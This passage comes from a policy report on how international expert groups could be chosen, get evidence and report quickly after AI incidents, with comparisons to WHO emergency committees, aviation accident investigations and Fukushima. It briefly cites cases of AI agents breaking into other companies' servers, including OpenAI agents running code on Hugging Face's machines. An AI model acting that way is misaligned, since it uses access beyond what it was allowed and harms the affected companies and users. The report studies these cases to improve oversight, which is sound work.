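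The evidence of conflicts of interest on the Emergency Committee itself was much weaker. Cohen and Carter identified three members besides the chair. One had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a vaccine and an antiviral. Another was a Japanese government official who said he could have no conflicts of interest with companies. The third had no personal conflict but worked for a British institute that tests vaccines and therefore deals closely with manufacturers. If WHO had published these facts in 2009, the speaker's fees might have caused a brief argument.

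WHO said it kept the names secret to protect members from outside influence. This is a serious reason, because a drug company or a government can lobby 16 people more easily if it knows who they are. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that Mackenzie told the review committee in April 2010 that nobody from the drug industry had approached him. But WHO published its standing vaccine advisers' names and summaries of their interests, and it never explained why they needed less protection. Secrecy also exposed the vaccine advisers to blame. David Salisbury, who chaired their group, said that journalists had abused its members over decisions they had not made.

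The most damaging suspicion was that people with ties to vaccine makers had pushed WHO into declaring a pandemic because the declaration would activate dormant contracts. Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reported that Britain, France, Canada and others had placed large orders weeks before the declaration. The review committee found that the declaration would trigger some purchase agreements, but the early orders make it harder to believe that the whole market depended on it.

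The review committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and drug companies. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. WHO had waited to declare the pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO considered serious enough to exclude anyone. WHO published these declared interests, along with all the members' names, only when the pandemic ended in August 2010. The reviewers understood the wish to protect members but concluded that secrecy had fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide. They also noted that the practice of withholding names came from committees that often meet for a single day, whereas the Emergency Committee served for more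 than a year.

According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of the 29 reviewers were on the roster themselves, so the reviewers were not complete outsiders. Mackenzie was originally a reviewer too, but he resigned while the review was under way. He is also listed among the people the reviewers interviewed, which was the right role for him.

The review recommended that WHO disclose members' identities, backgrounds and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them. Members would then serve a probationary period during which the public could comment. This suits a group that must work quickly, because the experts can start on the first day and the body can still remove someone if a serious conflict is found. The review also asked for an ethics officer and clear standards on which conflicts disqualify a person. The discussions could stay confidential so that members would speak frankly.

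WHO has since stopped keeping members' names secret, and its page on the 2024 mpox committee begins by naming the chair and vice-chair and giving their posts. But publishing names exposes members to pressure. After the 2022 rehearsal, the evaluators suggested training UN investigators to handle hostile social media campaigns, and an AI group would probably need the same training.

### Part of a standing panel

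A standing panel can avoid a new search by forming a group from its own members. The UN's AI panel is the obvious one to do this. Its open call attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026), eight days before the General Assembly voted.

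The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected to the panel itself as an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine, which abstained, objected to the Russian nominee, citing a potential conflict of interest in his links with state institutions, including a senior role at a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without voting against the other 39 nominees.

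The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and every other nationality has one. No group drawn from the panel can therefore have more than two members of the same nationality. The convener would still have to check regional balance, because 12 members chosen only for their skills could easily include nobody from Latin America.

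Nationality is also a poor guide to where people work. Eight members hold posts at American universities, although only two of them count as Americans. An Iranian who teaches in Pittsburgh may well understand conditions in both countries. But a government concerned about who employs the experts, and who could put pressure on them, would learn more from a list of workplaces.

The members' skills are the greater weakness. The General Assembly chose the 40 members to assess all the opportunities and risks of AI, so they include a physicist, a philosopher and specialists in children's rights and medical imaging. Only one of their biographies mentions cybersecurity. The biographies run to two or three sentences and surely leave things out, but a group formed after the Hugging Face breach would still have needed outside help. Unless somebody leaves, the panel cannot add permanent members to fill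 such a gap until the next appointments in 2029.

### Inviting people ad hoc: the bird flu meeting of 2012

A convener with neither a roster nor a suitable panel can invite experts directly. It can pick the best experts for the event, but the choice depends on its contacts, and nobody has vetted the people it invites beforehand.

In late 2011, news spread that two research teams had created bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in the United States. An American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details needed to repeat the experiments. WHO then invited 22 people to meet in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included the lead researchers of both studies, representatives of the two journals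 and of the research funders, and officials from countries that had supplied virus samples. The group also included directors of influenza laboratories linked to WHO, ethics experts and the acting chair of the American board.

The group agreed, though not unanimously, that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. It saw no practical way to print a shortened version and send the missing details only to those who needed them. It said the journals should wait until experts had looked further at laboratory safety and officials had explained the research to the public, and that the researchers should meanwhile continue their voluntary pause in such experiments.

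Critics objected that people close to the research had dominated the meeting. The objection is reasonable even if everyone there acted in good faith. The researchers and journals wanted to publish, the funders had paid for the work, and the influenza laboratories stood to benefit from the data. Few of those present specialised in preventing the misuse of biology. WHO replied that this was a small technical meeting on an urgent question and that a broader discussion would follow. Hardly anyone outside this group had read the unpublished papers, and the countries that supplied the viruses had a fair claim to be there.

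The American board changed its mind at the end of March, after reading revised versions of the papers and receiving further information. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The reversal suggests that the Geneva conclusion was defensible, but the split vote shows that informed people still disagreed about one of the papers. WHO held its broader consultation in February 2013, after both papers had appeared, which was too late for the people left out of the first meeting to influence publication. In 2012, WHO could have invited the same 22 people but let only those without a stake agree the conclusion, after the researchers had answered questions and left.

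Ad hoc invitation therefore works well for finding witnesses but not for choosing members. An expert group on AI could draw its members from a roster, and a member of the UN panel could chair it, as a Scientific Advisory Board member does in the OPCW's working groups.

### Experts who work for the companies

In AI, the people who understand the newest systems best often work for the companies that build them. They have seen models that nobody outside the company has tested, and they know which documented safeguards are not in use. They also receive salaries from these companies, hold shares in them and are bound by confidentiality agreements. Researchers at drug companies are in a similar position, but outside laboratories can usually study a virus independently, while outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

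Cohen and Carter recorded the two main positions on such experts. Karl Nicholson, an influenza researcher who had done paid work for industry, argued that excluding people with conflicts could deprive decision-makers of important new information. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion, wanted to consult these experts but keep them off decision-making committees. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the review of WHO's response, added that disclosing an interest is not enough when experts advise on policy.

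| Role for a company's expert | What the group gains | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full member | Technical knowledge throughout, including in the drafting | The expert can soften findings about an employer or harden them about a rival |
| Witness only | Answers to technical questions, with no vote or part in the drafting | The expert chooses what to mention, and members may not know what to ask |
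| Member who steps aside when a conflict arises | Knowledge on the topics where there is no conflict | The expert may be absent from the part that matters most |

The UN and the EU differ on whether panel members may work for AI companies. The AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The UN panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, though none of the biographies lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. Its members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the UN's published description includes no rule for what happens after a disclosure. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.

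The Hugging Face breach shows why it is hard to decide which members should step aside. No panel member works for OpenAI, so under a narrow rule nobody would have had to. But the panel has members from Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, and from Microsoft, which has invested heavily in it. Meta had also reported a break-in by its own model, so a Meta employee might prefer a mild judgment of OpenAI as a precedent. A useful rule would cover employees of the company under review, its large investors and its direct competitors. Such a rule would exclude three members of a 40-person panel, but in a group of 12 it might exclude everyone who has trained a large model.

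An urgent group should hear such people as witnesses rather than seat them as members. Members should question them together, keep a record and publish a list of those who gave evidence. Stepping aside can deal with smaller ties, such as an old research grant from one of the companies. Nobody should have to step aside merely for having published an opinion on AI risk, since almost everyone qualified has done so. But the convener should not pick only people who share an opinion.

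Witnesses are of little use unless some members know enough to challenge them. Such members can come from government testing institutes, university laboratories and independent evaluators, although evaluators depend on the companies for access and may hesitate to offend them. Former employees know more about how the companies work. A long cooling-off period would make them more independent but less useful, because their knowledge of the newest models would soon be out of date. Requiring them to have spent six months without shares in the company or a continuing duty of silence towards it seems a fair compromise.

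### A sample selection of twelve

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a body must choose 12 people from its roster of 120 by tomorrow, after one company's AI agents have broken into another's servers. Each person is counted once, under their main skill, and "independent" means having no current ties to either company or to its large investors or competitors.

| Main skill | On the roster | Free at once | Free and independent | Seats planned |
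| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building or testing AI agents | 30 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Investigating cyberattacks | 30 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Investigating accidents and assessing risk | 20 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Law and public policy | 30 | 16 | 15 | 2 |
| Risk communication | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 62 | 42 | 12 |

The body wants at least two members from each of the UN's five regions, no more than two of any nationality, and at least five women and five men. It has 42 people for 12 seats, but it would need all four available specialists in AI agents, and three of them are Americans. The rule on interests has already removed almost everyone with this skill, which is the rarest, and the limit on nationality now excludes one of the three Americans.

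The convener could seat a third American, but other governments would notice at once. It could seat someone from a competitor, but that would give the company under review an excuse to reject the findings. Or it could wait a week for other specialists to become free. The least harmful choice is probably to accept having only three specialists in AI agents, hear engineers from both companies as witnesses, and give the spare seat to a fourth investigator of cyberattacks.

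Two Americans and an Indian fill the three specialist seats. Of the other nine seats, seven must now go to Africa, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the rest of Asia-Pacific to meet the regional minimum. The convener can choose freely between regions for only two. One selection that works is this:

| Main skill | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Eastern Europe | Latin America and Caribbean | Western Europe and others |
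| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Accidents and risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Law and policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk communication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the three specialists in AI agents and both Eastern Europeans are men, five of the remaining seven members must be women. The convener can do this if the roster has enough women in the right fields and regions, but may have to pass over the most experienced accident investigator.

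Members may withdraw because of illness or an interest declared on the form. If each of the 12 has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, so the convener needs a reserve for every seat. The third American can stand in for either of the other two. Nobody can replace the Indian specialist without breaking the limit on nationality or the rule on interests, so the body should decide before any incident which it would relax. If it relaxes one, it can publish the exception and the reason with the members' names.

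## Getting evidence and writing to a deadline

Even a well-chosen expert group can spend its first week waiting for documents. The company whose model caused an AI incident usually holds the logs that explain it, and an advisory group has no power to demand them. However, several laws and codes now require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority within days. By the time the group meets, such a report may already contain much of what it needs, and the difficulty is getting a copy.

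### Who hears from the company, and when

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies between two and 15 days to submit a first report, depending on the kind of harm. This period starts when a company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

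| Rule | First report due | Who receives it | Who else may get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nobody named |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Nobody named |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Same | Nobody named |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same | Nobody named |
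| California | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | "Other governmental entities" |

California and New York also give a company only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's 72-hour period starts once the company has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion that one did.

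Under the EU Code, a company's first incident report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company can leave the root cause analysis for the updates, due at least every four weeks, or for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A group that meets in the first week could therefore learn what happened but perhaps not why. California requires much less: the date, whether the company was using the model internally, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement", according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

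No rule provides for sharing any of these reports with an international expert group. California's list of further recipients includes no foreign or international body. New York's term "other governmental entities" might cover another country's AI testing institute, but would hardly cover a panel of experts who serve in a personal capacity. Both states also exempt the reports from their public records laws, so nobody can obtain them through a records request. Each state will publish an annual summary containing only anonymised and aggregated information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

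The Hugging Face breach shows what an expert group could gain from receiving copies of the reports due under the Code. If the Code's five-day deadline had run from 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity, the first report would have been due on 24 July, three days after the company told the public. The first update would have been due by 21 August, a month before the UN panel published its brief. The first report might have added little to the public announcement, but the update could have included the root cause.

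None of the three texts stops a company from sending its incident report to others as well. A standing body could ask the leading developers to agree now to send it a copy of any such report, with trade secrets removed. Companies could break that promise when it mattered most, so a legal duty on regulators to forward the reports would be better. This would take only a sentence in each law, but legislators would have to trust the recipient to keep secrets. Neither change would produce reports of near misses, which these rules mostly do not cover.

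### Access by right: air accidents

In aviation, governments have dealt with the problem of access by giving certain states a right to take part in accident investigations. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), part of the rules under the main civil aviation treaty, puts the state where the accident happened in charge and lists who may join the investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that ICAO itself normally stays out unless the responsible states ask for help.

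The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and join the discussion of causes. Any other state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request may also take part, though the lead state can limit that state's role to the matters it helped with. A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries has weaker rights. Its expert may visit the scene, follow the investigation's progress and receive the final report, but sees only the facts that the lead state has approved for release.

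For an AI incident, the equivalent states might be those where the developer has its headquarters, where another company runs the model and where the affected computers are. Most developing countries would be in the weakest position because their citizens would have been harmed but they would have no developer or data centre. They could strengthen their position by offering experts, since Annex 13 rewards states that help when asked.

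The deadlines allow for incomplete knowledge. The first notification must go out even if details are missing. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and the final report must be public within 12 months if possible. If the investigators need longer, they must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. States may keep preliminary reports confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but Annex 13 recommends publishing them after accidents that attract heightened public attention. These early reports cover established facts and the progress of the investigation, and don't have to include the causes.

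Investigators must also recommend urgent preventive action as soon as they see the need. A state that receives such a recommendation has 90 days to report what it has done, or why it will do nothing. An AI group could likewise issue urgent warnings separately from its report, so that a bank, for example, could close a dangerous connection without waiting for the analysis.

Two features of aviation investigations will be hard to copy for AI. Investigators have a right to the flight recorders, whereas an AI group would have to ask the developer for its logs. Also, under Annex 13, the purpose of an investigation is not to assign blame, and there are limits on using cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, which makes people more willing to talk. AI companies would probably want the same protection, but the victims of an incident may object if the most informative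 evidence stays out of court.

### Access by consent: Fukushima

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, had no comparable right to enter Japan after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power station. The agency's fact-finding mission went "by agreement with the Government of Japan", according to its preliminary summary (IAEA (2011)). Mike Weightman, Britain's chief nuclear inspector, led the team of nearly 20 experts from a dozen countries, according to the mission's announcement (IAEA (2011)).

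The mission began on 24 May, 74 days after the tsunami, and gave the Japanese government its preliminary summary eight days later, on 1 June. Weightman presented the mission's report to ministers in Vienna later in June, according to UN News' *Japanese accident offers lessons for world on nuclear safety*. The experts worked quickly once they had access. The need for consent cannot explain the whole delay before the mission, since the plant was also dangerous to visit.

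The team visited three nuclear sites and received information from ministries, regulators and plant operators. It found that the authorities had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites, and it called for regulators to stay independent in all circumstances. It described its hosts as "extremely open", the response at the plant as "exemplary" and the longer-term protection of the public, including the evacuation, as "impressive and extremely well organized".

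A commission set up by Japan's parliament took a different approach. It held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed displaced residents and plant workers, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and reported in July 2012. It concluded that the relationship between the regulator and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to supervise. The commission called the accident "manmade", in a passage that beSpacific's *Report* quotes, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

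The two reports do not directly contradict each other. The IAEA team wanted early technical lessons, while the commission had far more time and looked for the causes. But governments that had only the IAEA's summary in June 2011 would have learned how helpful the regulators were, and not how close they had been to the company. A group in a hurry can easily make the mistake of relying on one party's account, because that party has the documents and the staff to explain them. The group can then miss why the accident happened, even if it gets every technical detail right.

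An AI group can reduce this risk by hearing from the victims and outside investigators before it hears from the developer, so it knows what to ask. A group should also trace each important claim to its origin, because five news articles that repeat one company's announcement are only one source.

### How to read faster

In medicine, researchers answer a question by carrying out a systematic review, a search for all the relevant studies under rules fixed in advance. It often takes more than a year. A rapid review follows the same steps but shortens most of them:

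1. The reviewers ask one narrow question instead of several.
2. They search one or two databases, often only for recent work in English, and skip most unpublished material.
3. One person, instead of two working separately, decides which studies are relevant.
4. One person extracts the facts, and a second checks some of them.
5. The reviewers judge the quality of the studies only for the results that matter most to the decision.
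6. They describe the results in words if there is no time to combine them statistically.
7. Outside reviewers get days instead of weeks.

Watt, Cameron and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid versus full systematic reviews*, compared the two kinds of review for four medical procedures. The main conclusions did not differ much, though the full reviews gave more detail. This is reassuring, but four topics are too few to show how often a rapid review goes wrong.

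Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, tested the shortcuts on a much larger scale by recalculating the main result of each of 2,512 full reviews as if the reviewers had used them. Searching only PubMed, a large medical database, affected the results least, but about 10% still changed by more than about 20%. Other shortcuts, such as leaving out older or smaller studies, had larger effects. Depending on the shortcut, between 5% and 34% of the results changed by at least 30%. A changed number does not always change the conclusion, so these figures probably overstate how often a decision-maker would get the wrong advice.

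People who use reviews seem willing to accept some risk of a wrong answer in return for a faster review. In *Trading certainty for speed*, Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017) asked 325 decision-makers and guideline developers what risk they would tolerate, and the median answer was 10%.

An urgent group should save time by narrowing its search and still have two people select the studies. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. If 20 documents matter, one reader would miss two or three of them on average, while a pair would usually find them all. At a minute each, a second reader could get through 400 summaries in less than seven hours. A language model could also serve as an extra reader, preferably one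 not made by the company under review.

These figures come from medicine, where databases list most of the important studies. Much of the evidence on an AI incident consists of company posts, server logs and interviews, so a group is more likely to miss a document because nobody has released it than because the group failed to search for it. The group can use the medical studies to help decide which checks to keep, but not to estimate how often its own conclusions will be wrong.

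### Confidence and disagreement

Some findings in a fast assessment will be almost certain and others little more than informed guesses, and readers need to be able to tell them apart. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses two scales for this. Confidence describes how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Likelihood describes how probable something is, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66%.

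Writers easily confuse probability with confidence. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had assessed "with 95-100% confidence" that AI would make cybercrime more effective by 2027. The range is better read as a probability, and it does not indicate how much evidence the agency had or whether its analysts agreed.

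A rapid-response group will seldom have enough data to give numerical probabilities. If 9 of its 12 members expect another breach within a year, it should report that count rather than a 75% probability, because the share of members who expect a breach doesn't measure how likely one is. For most findings, the group can state high, medium or low confidence and give the reason in one sentence. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a group could have had high confidence that OpenAI's agents had run code on Hugging Face's machines, since both companies said so, but only low confidence in any forecast of the next incident.

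The group also needs a rule for disagreement. Governments take consensus seriously, but one holdout can delay the report, and members in a hurry may agree on wording so vague that nobody can object to it. A majority vote is quicker, but a government can dismiss a narrow result as political. The group could try for consensus until a set time, then vote only on the findings still in dispute. It should publish the count and let the minority explain its view in a paragraph. The American biosecurity board's 12 to 6 vote on one of the bird flu papers showed governments how divided the experts were, which a compromise text would have hidden.

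Companies and governments should be able to comment on the report but not block it. Under Annex 13, the investigating state sends its draft to the other states involved and gives them 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It must either include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comment to the report. A rapid-response group could also append comments but allow only 48 hours for them. It should tell the companies at the start when the draft will arrive so that their engineers and lawyers are available.

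### Choosing the form of the output

The times in this table are rough estimates for a group that already has its members.

| Form | Time needed | What it is good for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oral briefing | 1 to 5 days | Telling officials what the experts know, suspect and cannot yet answer | Nobody outside the room can check it |
| Short note | 1 to 2 weeks | Answering one question in a page or two | Little room for evidence or dissent |
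| Preliminary report | About 30 days | Setting out the facts and a first judgment | Readers may treat it as final |
| Versioned document | As long as the first version takes, plus updates | Situations in which the facts keep changing | Readers may go on quoting an old version |

A group can brief officials in the first week, publish a note in the second, and then turn the note into a report with a version number and a list of changes. A report based on Hugging Face's first reconstruction of the breach would have needed a correction within days, and a version number would have made that correction routine.

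The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI by independent experts first published in January 2025, is a recent precedent for adding shorter updates to an annual report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the lead writers of its 2026 edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Since January, AI developers had widely adopted a way of training models to reason through problems. One study had found that between January and August, the length of software tasks the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

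They therefore published two Key Updates before the next full report:

| Publication | Date | Days since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | 15 October 2025 | About 260 |
| Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | 41 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 70 |

Independent experts wrote the updates to the International AI Safety Report (*First key update*, 2025; *Second key update*, 2025). An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD reviewed them but "provided technical feedback only" (*Second key update*, 2025). The governments could therefore point out mistakes without negotiating the text line by line. Each update also took less time because it covered only part of the full report's subject. The second full report, by contrast, drew on more than 100 experts (PR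 Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

The dates do not show how long each update took to write, because the team could have worked on both at once. But Bengio and his colleagues cited measurements that ran to August, so they published some of their evidence within six to eleven weeks of the measurements. That is fast for a text that 30 countries support, but slower than an incident group would need to be, and neither update responded to a single event. The updates are a better model for tracking capabilities between annual reports, when reviewers are already in place, than for responding in the first weeks after an accident.

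### A sample plan for 30 days

Day 1 of this plan is the group's first meeting. Each shortcut removes a check that a slower assessment would include, so the plan adds a smaller check in its place.

| Days | Task | Check dropped | What replaces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | Agree on one question, request documents, hear the victims, and brief the convening authority orally on day 5 | Public consultation on the question | Publish the question and invite evidence |
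| 8–14 | Search for documents with two readers, question the developer, and publish a short note on day 14 | A full search in all languages and databases | List what the group searched and ask experts in each region what is missing |
| 15–21 | Trace each claim to its origin and assign levels of confidence | A second extraction of every fact, and new tests of the model | A second member checks the facts on which the findings depend |
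| 22–30 | Draft the report, give the companies 48 hours and two outside reviewers three days, vote on disputed findings, and publish version 1 | A month or more of comments from states | Append unresolved comments and set a date for version 2 |

The most serious loss is probably new tests. Without them, the group depends on the developer's description of what the model can do, and careful reading can't correct a misleading description. If a government testing institute already has access to the model, the group should ask it on day 1 to run one or two tests that could change the answer.

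The reporting deadlines only partly fit this plan. Suppose the group meets two days after a company learns that its model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company files each report on the last permitted day. The company would file the New York report on day 2, the first EU report on day 4 and the California report on day 14. The first EU update would arrive on day 32, just after publication. That is reason enough to plan a second version, perhaps for day 60, and to leave the root cause open in the first if the evidence is limited.

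The last week is also when a group is most likely to go beyond its mandate. Its members have spent a month with the problem, officials are asking them what to do, and a firm recommendation will attract more attention than a list of findings. The International AI Safety Report avoids specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate requires its summary reports to be "non-prescriptive". A group under similar rules can write that disconnecting the test environment from the internet would have prevented the breach, if the evidence supports that, and can compare the costs of several ways of disconnecting it. It should not write that governments must ban such tests, because a government that dislikes the ban could use the mandate to reject the whole report. One member should read the final draft only to look for policy demands like this. Members who want a ban can argue for it in their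 own names after the report is out.

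## How fast past groups met and reported

Past expert groups usually worked quickly once they met, but often took weeks or months to meet. The table shows the length of each of the three intervals in seven cases. All five WHO committees published their first advice within two days of starting, but they first met between 13 and 265 days after WHO learned of the relevant outbreak.

| Case | Notification | First meeting | Event to notification | Notification to first meeting | First meeting to first output | Where most of the time went |
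| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza, 2009 | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | At least 25 days | 13 days | Same day | Late notification, then identifying the virus |
| Ebola, 2014 | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | About 3 months | 136 days | 2 days | Reluctance to convene |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | Several weeks | 22 days | 1 day | Convening, then disagreement |
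| Mpox, 2022 | 13 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | Unknown | 41 days | 2 days | Convening, then disagreement |
| Mpox, 2024 | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | Unknown | 265 days | Same day | Waiting until the virus spread further |
| Flight MH17 | 17 July 2014 | 14 August 2014 | Same day | 28 days | 12 days | Setting up a new group |
| CFC-11 | 16 May 2018 | 9 November 2018 | About 6 years | 177 days | About 6 months | Detection, then waiting for the annual session |

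Some of these dates involve a choice. The 2024 mpox row starts with WHO's first public notice about the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If it started in late July 2024, when the virus was reaching neighbouring countries, the second interval would be about three weeks. The CFC-11 row uses the day the treaty's members commissioned the work, because the expert panels already existed. The median second interval is 41 days, or 28 with the later mpox start. The UN AI panel took 62 days from notification to first output, which would rank fifth if it were added to the seven cases.

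### Arranging a meeting can take two days

The 2009 influenza committee met the day after WHO started choosing its members. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) reports that Mexico's surveillance system gave its first alert on 18 March. WHO's regional office learned from local press reports of an outbreak in the pig-farming community of La Gloria and asked Mexico about it. On 12 April Mexico replied that the event might be an international emergency, according to WHO's review committee.

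Nobody yet knew which virus was responsible. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States matched samples from Mexico to a new virus found in two Californian children. The committee met by teleconference on 25 April. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO declares public health emergency as US swine flu cases rise* (2009), it identified gaps in the clinical and epidemiological data but still agreed that this was an emergency. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency the same day. The committee met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to Hardiman's *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012).

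WHO was just as quick in 2014, when it announced the Ebola meeting on 5 August and held it the next day, according to Scoop's *Ebola* (2014). ICAO took 16 days from agreeing on its MH17 task force to opening the first meeting. WHO had a roster, a written procedure and a telephone line, while ICAO had to create a group and bring officials to Montreal in August. A standing procedure may therefore shorten the wait for a first meeting by about two weeks, but only after someone has decided to use it.

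### Why Ebola took 138 days and COVID-19 took 30

WHO published its first notice about Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014, when the country had reported 49 cases and 29 deaths (WHO, *Disease Outbreak News*, 2014). The Emergency Committee met on 6 and 7 August, according to WHO's statement, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August. By then the four affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases.

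The delay came before anyone asked the experts. By then 136 days had passed, and the experts took two days to agree that the outbreak met every condition. WHO's staff knew the disease, and earlier outbreaks had mostly ended within months. Senior staff also discussed a declaration in June 2014 but feared that the affected countries would see it as hostile, according to internal emails obtained by the Associated Press. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* also criticizes the criteria for giving more weight to the number of cases than to whether a country needed outside help. The West African health services needed help long before August.

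WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened a committee on COVID-19 22 days after WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019. The virus was new and resembled SARS, and within two weeks a case had appeared in Thailand. WHO had also been criticised for five years over its response to Ebola. The committee had 15 members, according to one of them, Jee (2020), in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*.

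This time the experts had too little information from China to decide on 22 January. The next day they split almost equally and advised that it was too early to declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January, after more cases had appeared abroad, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. Of the 30 days, 22 passed before the first meeting and eight after it.

The two kinds of delay need different remedies. For Ebola, WHO needed to set a deadline for deciding whether to convene a meeting, or give experts the right to demand one. For COVID-19, it needed a second meeting soon after the first, and it held one within a week. A body that expects its experts to be uncertain should schedule the second meeting before the first ends.

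Members of the COVID-19 committee also complained that they could only say yes or no. Tedros wanted an intermediate level of alert, but in 2024 governments instead added a higher one, the pandemic emergency. *To tier or not to tier* argues that an intermediate level would not have been feasible. Even without a new legal level, a committee can publish a warning that explains what would change its decision.

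### The Director-General against the majority

In May 2022 mpox, a viral disease that had mostly circulated in Africa, began to spread in Europe among people with no travel links to Africa. WHO's committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring an emergency. It noted that few patients were severely ill but that the virus was spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks.

A month later, reported cases had grown from about 3,000 to more than 16,000. The committee met again on 21 July and could not agree. Tedros told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. On 23 July he declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) anyway. It was the first time a Director-General had overruled the committee, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025).

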